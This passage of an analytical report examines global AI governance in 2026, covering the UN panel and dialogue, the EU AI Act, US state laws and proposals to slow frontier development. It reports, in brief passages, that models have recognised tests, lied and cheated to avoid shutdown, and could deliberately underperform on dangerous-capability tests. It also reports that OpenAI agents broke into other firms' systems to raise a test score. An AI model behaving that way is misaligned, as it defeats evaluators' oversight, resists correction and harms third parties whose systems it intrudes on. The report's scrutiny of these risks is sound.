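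| First dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | 5 days | 162.5 | 0 |
| Second dialogue, New York | May 2027 (planned) | about 10 months | – | – |

The ECI record rose by almost 24 points before the resolution and by another 12.5 between the resolution and the report. The longest 50% time horizon grew about 60-fold between October 2023 and August 2025, from 3.5 minutes to more than three and a half hours, though much of that growth came at short horizons, where it was easier.

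The experts worked much faster than the governments. Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. She said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript. That is about 7% of the 647 days since the Compact. Negotiating the resolution took more than half of those 647 days, and choosing the members took up to 178 days.

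The UN selected the scientific panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. A panel of a few well-known researchers could have started sooner, but governments in Africa or Latin America would probably have had less reason to trust its findings.

### What each body can do

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. They document where scientists agree and disagree, and their work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to the panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the dialogue meets regularly so that governments and others can share experiences and good practice and build common approaches. The panel presents its annual reports at the dialogue.

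If the panel found strong evidence that a new type of model helped beginners make dangerous viruses, it could publish the evidence and present it to governments at the next dialogue. It could not advise them to restrict the model, nor could it order the developer to delay a release. Even if all the governments agreed that the problem was urgent, any obligation would still have to come from national law or a separate agreement.

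The panel's mandate excludes military AI, including weapons that choose their own targets. The panel therefore cannot assess "killer robots", which Guterres named as his chief concern when he opened the Geneva dialogue, according to The Stack.

Reporters at the launch questioned whether a panel that made no recommendations could achieve much. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. He pointed out that the US government had just restored access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, after withdrawing it. An AFP reporter argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had described climate change for decades, and that this had not worked.

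Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel and make it harder to provide evidence. He cited the IPCC as a warning because governments had wrangled over its summaries. His argument is persuasive as long as another body turns the evidence into policy. Ressa said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but the global dialogue there has no power to prescribe either.

### What governments left out of the resolution

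The advisory body had proposed more than a panel and a dialogue. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommends seven new institutions or arrangements:

| Proposal in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | In resolution 79/325 |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | In resolution 79/325 |
| AI standards exchange | Not in the resolution |
| Capacity development network | Not in the resolution |
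| Global fund for AI | Not in the resolution; still a proposal in November 2026 |
| Global AI data framework | Not in the resolution |
| AI office within the UN Secretariat | Not in the resolution |

Governments negotiated the resolution informally, so the comparison does not show who opposed the other five proposals or whether they ever appeared in a draft. The two proposals that governments adopted impose no duties and cost relatively little, while the fund and the capacity network would have needed much more money. Even the panel depends on donors, including Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network foundation, according to Fudan University.

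The omissions matter because the panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Guterres was still proposing a fund to address this more than two years after the advisory body did, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news report carried by allAfrica. Governments without technical staff can now read the panel's evidence and speak at the dialogue, but they still lack the means to test a model.

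### What the panel found about speed

According to the panel's preliminary report, AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. The evidence on capabilities consists largely of test scores, which run to May 2026:

| Test | Earlier best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% in 2023 | about 95% |
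| FrontierMath | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

The panel also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. METR's estimate of 131 days, a little over four months, is at the fast end of that range.

The panel describes problems with safeguards but does not measure a trend. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that companies choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they answer almost every question correctly on a growing number of these tests. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and some have lied and cheated in laboratory experiments to avoid being shut down.

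These problems are worse in combination. If a model recognises a test for biological weapons knowledge and deliberately answers badly, an evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell it apart from a model that knows very little.

The panel describes several possible remedies, each with a practical obstacle. Evaluators could test models in realistic environments and keep making them harder, but these environments cost more than sets of questions. They could study what happens inside a model, but for a closed model they need the developer's permission. They could also monitor how models behave after release, but there is no common standard for analysing how people use them while protecting privacy.

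The panel found that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded their risk thresholds. But companies set these thresholds themselves, as they do under the Seoul commitments, and no outsider verifies them by a standard method. The panel called the institutions that could assess risks independently "embryonic" and warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophe.

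This is good evidence that safeguards are inadequate, but weaker evidence about how quickly they are improving. In discussing the gap, the panel gives figures for the growth of capabilities but no comparable measure for testing, oversight or law, so readers can't tell how much further behind governments fall each year.

### How the authors qualify the report

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on it, so the most contested findings needed the most evidence, and that the result was the minimum they all accepted. The report's disclaimer is more cautious, describing a "broad consensus" in which no member is expected to endorse every point. Requiring consensus can remove hopeful findings as well as alarming ones, so the report does not necessarily understate the danger.

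Bengio emphasised that nobody knows how AI will develop. He said some researchers believed progress had plateaued, and although there was no evidence for this, companies could "hit a wall" within a month. Others expected the exponential trend to continue, or to speed up as AI did more of AI development. He wanted governments to prepare for all these possibilities and thought they were unprepared for rapid progress.

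The panel also lists subjects on which it lacks good evidence. According to Fudan University's summary, they include effects on productivity and jobs, chemical and biological misuse, environmental harm, and how well governance tools work in practice. The last gap affects the panel's main finding, because it is hard to say exactly how far existing rules lag without knowing how well they work.

Because the report was produced quickly, its figures were only one to two months old at publication, about as old as those in the International AI Safety Report, which covers many of the same topics. But they soon became dated, as the ECI record rose by 11.5 points in the 131 days between the report and the release of Claude Fable 5.2, almost as much as in the 309 days between the resolution and the report.

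The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and publishes shorter thematic briefs in the meantime. On 22 November 2026, it released one about helping countries build AI capacity. Such briefs can update the evidence on one subject at a time, much like the Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report.

### What the Geneva dialogue produced

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments took part than had signed any AI summit declaration.

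Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Taken literally, this figure is slightly too high. In February, 86 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration on AI, and no more than about 30 UN members can have missed the Geneva meeting. At least 56 of the 163 delegations in Geneva were therefore from countries that had signed it, which leaves at most 107 newcomers. He probably meant a narrower set of discussions, such as the major governance initiatives in which, according to the panel's report, 118 countries take no part. The Geneva meeting still included many governments that earlier efforts had missed.

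The discussions covered four themes: opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. Speakers on safety complained that developers often built safeguards without good evidence or enough human oversight, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Costa Rica's technology minister argued that countries could keep different rules as long as they connected them through shared standards and evidence. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research group in India, said the lack of oversight capacity was one of the least discussed divides between countries.

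The main written result is the Co-Chairs' Summary, which covers the discussions and the areas where views were starting to converge. It is the chairs' account of the meeting, so it commits no government to anything. Six months earlier, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested a more ambitious goal, a Global AI Governance Roadmap that would move governments "from fragmentation to execution". The Geneva meeting does not seem to have produced such a roadmap.

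According to IISD, Guterres set four priorities for the Geneva meeting: safety, red lines (limits that AI developers or users must never cross), capacity and transparency. Governments do not seem to have agreed on any red lines there, and the next dialogue is not until May 2027. At METR's usual rate, the length of task that the best models can do would grow about fivefold in the ten months between the two meetings.

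### The United States and China

The United States opposed the UN's approach before the dialogue first met. It was the only country to push back when the UN launched the dialogue in New York in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In New Delhi the following February, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

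A month before the New York launch, the Assembly had nonetheless adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The United States may have tolerated a panel and a dialogue because neither could impose anything on American companies. It would find a framework with independent oversight much harder to accept.

China strongly supported a global framework at the same launch, and warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". But its support comes with conditions. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in November 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, and warned countries against overstretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers. He was probably referring to American limits on technology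 exports, so China's idea of good governance includes better access to technology as well as safety.

China is also building its own organisation. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO, a new Shanghai-based body with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. WAICO focuses on infrastructure and skills for developing countries and works alongside the UN process. China therefore has another place to pursue its aims if the UN moves slowly.

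Chinese support cannot make up for American opposition. The panel estimates the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China 15%. A framework that the United States rejected would leave out the country where companies develop most frontier models.

### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for AI risk management "within the next year" and said it should be "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not implement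 these alone.

He was less demanding in another statement that day. According to allAfrica, he told reporters that the call from Bridgetown was for states to "begin discussions on" a framework. Governments could begin discussions with a single meeting, but to develop a framework they would have to agree on its contents. The next day, he spoke to the Security Council of "working toward" a framework, as paraphrased in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

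The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

The clearest government support came from countries already calling for stronger controls. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. Finland's minister said the summit had heeded the earlier Finnish and Norwegian call to control frontier models, according to Telecompaper's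 *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Mottley's and Macron's ideas would not need a global agreement, because a group of countries with enough customers could set such conditions. An American company would then have to comply or give up those sales. The EU has a great deal of bargaining power, far more than Barbados has alone.

The larger powers promised less. Fu supported the UN's role in a speech the next day, but Xinhua's report of it contains no commitment to the one-year target. The United States does not seem to have replied publicly by 5 December. Two months earlier, Kratsios had told the Security Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("Security Council discusses AI development and security risks"). At the same meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and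 that international dialogue must rest on consensus. A consensus rule would let any one government delay the framework.

### Whether a year is realistic

The UN's record suggests several possible timetables for a framework. The next table starts each timetable on 23 November 2026 and shows how much the 50% time horizon would grow over that period at METR's central estimate.

| Pace | Length | Date of the agreed text | Growth in time horizon |
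|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact to resolution | 338 days | 27 October 2027 | 6-fold |
| Guterres's target | 1 year | 23 November 2027 | 7-fold |
| Advisory body to resolution | about 22 months | September 2028 | about 35-fold |

The 338-day pace would meet the target with almost a month to spare, but it covers only the negotiation of details, because governments had already agreed in the Compact to create the panel and the dialogue. They have made no such agreement on a risk framework. To finish by 23 November 2027 at that pace, they would have to agree in principle by 20 December 2026. The 22-month pace is the better comparison because it includes the time it took to develop a proposal and win support for it.

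Both timetables could be too optimistic, because resolution 79/325 placed no duties on companies or governments. Independent oversight of advanced models would require companies to give outsiders access, and governments to agree on who those outsiders were and what happened after a bad result. The network of AI institutes, whose ten members shared a technical purpose, took 610 days from its founding meeting to publish a non-binding guide to testing.

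Governments may, however, work faster this time. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The New York dialogue also falls halfway through the year, so governments could discuss a draft there without arranging a new meeting. And they can agree quickly on general principles, as they did in 147 days for the Bletchley Declaration.

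A short, voluntary set of principles is therefore possible by November 2027, but working oversight of frontier models by then is very unlikely, especially without American support. Guterres will not be in office to press for either, since his term ends 38 days after the call. Governments had not yet chosen his successor when he made the call, but he said he would advise that person to treat control of AI as necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

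## Does the difference in pace show that governance is failing?

Frontier AI advances much faster than governments can make and apply binding agreements, but this alone does not show that governance is failing. Governments can agree on voluntary texts within months, and the European Union and three American states have turned some of AI companies' promises into law. The more serious weakness is that none of these texts or laws sets a common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

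### The argument

People who think governance is too slow usually reason as follows:

1. Frontier capabilities change faster than governments can make agreements.
2. Rules written for older systems miss the risks of newer ones.
3. The world is therefore less protected as time passes.

The conclusion also assumes that only new agreements protect people. Companies' safeguards, national regulators and ordinary criminal law offer some protection too, and they may improve while diplomats are still negotiating.

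Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt 100 serious attacks with AI in 2024 and safeguards stop half of them, so 50 succeed. In 2026, better models lead to 1,000 attempts. If safeguards now stop 90%, 100 attacks succeed, and people are worse off even though the safeguards are much better. If safeguards stop 97%, only 30 succeed, and people are safer than before. Capabilities grow by the same amount in both cases, so their growth alone can't show whether protection has fallen. The UN scientific panel had figures for the growth of capabilities but no comparable ones for safeguards, so the conclusion is plausible but unproven.

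### Collingridge and Marchant

The argument is much older than current AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described a dilemma for anyone who wants to control a new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects well. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is difficult and expensive.

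Acting faster doesn't solve Collingridge's dilemma. A government that regulated language models in 2019 would have had to base its rules on GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic. Waiting until 2026 provides far better evidence, but by then more than a billion people use AI, which makes it harder to control.

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, edited a 2011 book on what he called the "pacing problem". He argued that many laws assume the world doesn't change, and that legislatures, regulators and courts were becoming slower while technology sped up. One of his examples is an American air pollution law from 1990. Congress tied a series of increasingly strict duties to the ozone limit of the time, although the law also required regulators to review that limit every five years. When they changed it in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and long court cases followed.

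Marchant accepted that some delay is useful, because early rules can lock in a poor technology, but he thought such cases were exceptions. He saw two remedies: slowing technology down or making law more adaptable. He thought a slowdown was highly unlikely for any technology with great economic or military value. To make law more adaptable, he suggested general principles, regular reviews, laws that expire automatically, independent expert bodies and supervised self-regulation. The same book includes a chapter by Abbott (2011), *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, so an international approach was already under discussion in 2011.

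Several authors now apply these ideas to AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) contrast exponential AI development with "linear" oversight, but they don't measure its speed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) is more optimistic because legislatures can amend laws and courts can reinterpret old ones, but it predicts that the pacing problem will return if future AI differs greatly from today's.

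### The G7 code of conduct

Governments can make agreements quickly if voluntary texts count as agreements. The Bletchley Declaration took 147 days, and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers took 163. The next table compares the G7 code with the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models.

| Milestone | G7 code of conduct | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 20 May 2023 | 21 April 2021 |
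| Agreed text | 30 October 2023 (163 days) | 21 May 2024 (3 years 1 month) |
| First output | April 2025 (about 23 months) | 10 July 2025 (about 4 years 3 months) |
| Legal effect | – | 2 August 2025 (about 4 years 3 months) |

At their summit in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders asked ministers to begin discussions on generative AI by the end of 2023. The group published a code of conduct two days before the Bletchley summit opened, and no model set a new ECI record during the negotiations. The code lists eleven actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems, such as testing for risks before release, publishing a model's capabilities and limits, and protecting it from theft.

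The code set no deadline for companies to show that they were following it. The OECD opened a questionnaire for them on 7 February 2025, 466 days after the G7 published the code, and the first answers appeared that April. Most of the delay therefore came after governments had agreed on the code. By the day the questionnaire opened, the ECI record had risen by 16.5 points.

The Seoul commitments produced their first output about twice as fast as the G7 code. They gave companies a deadline, and new safety frameworks had appeared within 258 days of the text being agreed. The first reports under the G7 code, which set no deadline, took almost 18 months. The lack of a deadline is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the OECD also had to design a common questionnaire, but companies had no date to work towards until the questionnaire was ready.

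The reports are also voluntary, and companies write them about themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they vary substantially, which makes companies hard to compare. So governments can keep up with AI when they write down good practice, but they are much slower to find out whether anyone follows it.

Even the quickest agreements may soon be too slow. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. If frontier models as a whole improved at twice the rate METR usually estimates, the length of the tasks they can do would grow almost fivefold in 147 days, instead of about twofold.

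### Disagreement and procedure

Slow procedures explain some of the delays in international AI governance. For example, the EU took 617 days to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty despite a large majority in favour. Fewer formal steps would have saved time even if no one had changed their position.

Governments still lack the shared risk thresholds they planned in Seoul. Slow procedure cannot be the reason, because ministers could have published a proposal without ratification or a vote in parliament. The United States supported that plan but refused to sign even the non-binding Paris declaration nine months later, so a faster procedure would only have led to the disagreement sooner.

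The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that negotiations can take a long time when countries have different priorities and values, and that coordination has drawbacks because a common rule limits each country's freedom to experiment. A government that believes the rule is wrong may reasonably prefer no agreement to a quick one. Comparing the speed of AI and diplomacy treats every delay as a failure to keep up, even though some governments never wanted the agreement.

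Where the obstacle is procedure, governments can set deadlines, prepare laws in parallel or let an expert body update technical details. These measures achieve little if governments disagree about whether to restrict AI developers at all. In that case, a smaller group of willing countries has a better chance. The Paris Call took that route in 49 days, but it still has no risk limits.

### Whether rules must change with each model

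A good rule does not have to mention a particular technology. Fraud is illegal whether the criminal uses a letter, a telephone or a cloned voice. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general laws like this, including those on negligence, contracts and defective products, can handle most new technology without special AI statutes.

Dickinson's argument depends on the difference between a rule and a standard. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, drivers know exactly what is required, but lawmakers have to choose the number in advance. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, is easier to write but leaves a court to decide later what was unreasonable. When technology changes quickly, rules need frequent revision, while courts can apply an old standard to new facts.

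Dickinson accepts that law is slow. Unlike most people who complain about the pacing problem, he thinks legislators should usually not write a detailed regulation if it may be useless by the time it takes effect. He also warns that large companies can shape technical rules to keep out smaller competitors. He thinks new products should be legal by default and courts should act when someone is harmed.

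This approach works best when the harm is limited and a victim can prove who caused it. If an AI system leaks a customer's medical records, a court can order the responsible company to pay. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI harms are often hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that model developers, application builders and users may share responsibility. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, compensation could not undo the deaths, and the developer might not have enough money to pay the victims.

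General standards, such as those in the Council of Europe's technology-neutral treaty, also need up-to-date tests. A law could forbid developers to release models that give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. That rule would suit a model from 2024 as well as one from 2030, but regulators would have to keep revising the tests they use to apply it.

Rules become outdated faster when they measure the wrong thing. Many laws on frontier AI rely on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly through larger pretraining, the initial stage of learning from vast amounts of data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that companies have also turned to "reasoning", which uses more computing power when a model answers. A law based only on the computing power used in training could therefore fail to cover a dangerous model.

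### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act had this weakness, but its history shows that lawmakers can adapt a text while negotiating it. The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI mainly by its intended use, such as hiring staff or grading exams, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | European Commission's proposal |
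| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | EU governments' negotiating position, which covers general-purpose AI |
| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament's position, with duties for developers of foundation models |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement on the final rules |
| 21 May 2024 | Final adoption |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Start of duties for developers of general-purpose models |
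| 2 August 2026 | Start of the Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

The EU AI Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to document them and have a policy on copyright. If a model could create what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A faster legislative process might have finished before ChatGPT's release and left these duties out.

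The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. A model trained with slightly less, but designed to reason for a long time before it answers, might be just as good at planning a cyberattack as one trained with twice the threshold amount. Only the model above the threshold would automatically fall under the stricter duties. However, the Commission can also designate the other model because of its capabilities, and it can adjust the threshold without a new Act, so an outdated threshold doesn't necessarily make the whole law obsolete.

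The Act's duties for general-purpose models began five days before OpenAI released GPT-5. Developers of new models had to comply from then on, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year. When it gained that power in August 2026, the ECI record was at least 33 points higher than when governments adopted the Act. The rules still applied to the newer models despite this rise in capabilities.

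Some parts came late. The Code of Practice, which gives developers detailed advice on how to comply, was due by 2 May 2025 and came out 69 days later. In November 2025, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The proposal left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged, so the longest delays were outside the part of the Act most relevant to frontier AI.

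The Act is good evidence that slow legislation can cover new AI systems, but weaker evidence that it makes them safe. Under the Code, companies that build the most capable models write their own safety frameworks and decide which risks to accept, subject to the Commission's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was too early to assess in detail how the Act and other new laws would change companies' practices or the risks. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so that judgment still seems reasonable.

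### From the Seoul promises to state law

American states have made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public.

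New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

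| Instrument | Start of the duty or deadline | Time since the Seoul commitments | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 10 February 2025 | 265 days | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 438 days | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 590 days | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 955 days | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | about 955 days | Yes |

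A company that kept its voluntary Seoul promise published its framework almost 11 months before California's law took effect and nearly two years before New York's and Illinois's will take effect. The promise gave legislators working examples to copy. Without it, they would have had to invent the contents of a framework or wait for a few companies to develop them. The laws added penalties, which the Seoul text lacked. Comparing the speeds of soft law and binding law therefore understates how connected they are.

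California also shows that binding law can be quick. Its legislature took up SB 53 in early 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect 94 days later. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, exactly a year before signing SB 53. California therefore took almost 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 to bring a law into force, and that law requires less of developers. SB 53 moved faster partly because lawmakers dropped the provisions that companies opposed most.

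SB 53 does not restore the strongest part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain too high. The law makes it harder for companies to secretly ignore their own frameworks, which they can be fined for breaking, but a company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge a few weeks after the law took effect.

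State laws are also a limited substitute for an international agreement. California can regulate most of the leading American developers because they are based or do business there, but it has much less influence over a Chinese company that releases an open-weight model. The EU can set conditions for companies that sell in its market. Neither can require other governments to adopt its rules, although a company may find it easier to use one framework everywhere than to write one for each place.

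### Slowing AI development

The other way to narrow the gap is to slow AI down, which Marchant considered highly unlikely. In 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies began to argue for it. OpenAI had paused its training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

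Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), explaining why he now supported a slowdown but had seen little point in one in 2023. Early models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have learned little about controlling dangerous AI from studying them. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work.

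On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment (making a model behave in line with human values and intentions) and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic said no particular incident had prompted the decision. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable.

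The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The postponement is much shorter than the training delay because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can still use existing models to write code, run smaller experiments and find better training methods, and the company can use the results in the next model when training begins.

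Longer restrictions would have a larger effect. Amodei proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that the 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggested limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, and having an independent auditor check that they comply.

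| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later | Lifland |
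| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI about a year later | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are not fully independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other authors in the table write for the project. Lifland also stresses that the results for waiting periods are the middle of a very wide range. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the exact number of days, because a company that cuts back its research loses more progress than one that postpones a single step.

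The delay might also achieve things that the figure of two or three days doesn't measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, the model will be safer to train even if it arrives almost as soon. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether it will. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. METR's staff now have employee-like access to Anthropic, so they may be able to check.

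In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. The comparison assumes that disaster is close and that developers will learn little on the way. Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he believes careful developers can make it safe.

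A company that slows down alone also risks helping its competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for weakening its safety policy in February. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by continuing even if all would prefer to slow down together. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, but says some useful ways of doing so are legally difficult without government support.

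A six-week delay is shorter than even the 49 days it took to agree on the Paris Call. The 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait would not quite have covered the preparation of the Bletchley Declaration. Larsen and Dean propose a one-year delay, which would be long enough for an agreement like the UN resolution, which came 338 days after the Global Digital Compact, but far too short for a treaty like the Council of Europe's.

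Lifland believes that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for that long alone and keep its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline does not limit what either country may build. A long slowdown would need a much more demanding agreement, with ways to check compliance, and governments would have to negotiate it before the slowdown could give them extra time.
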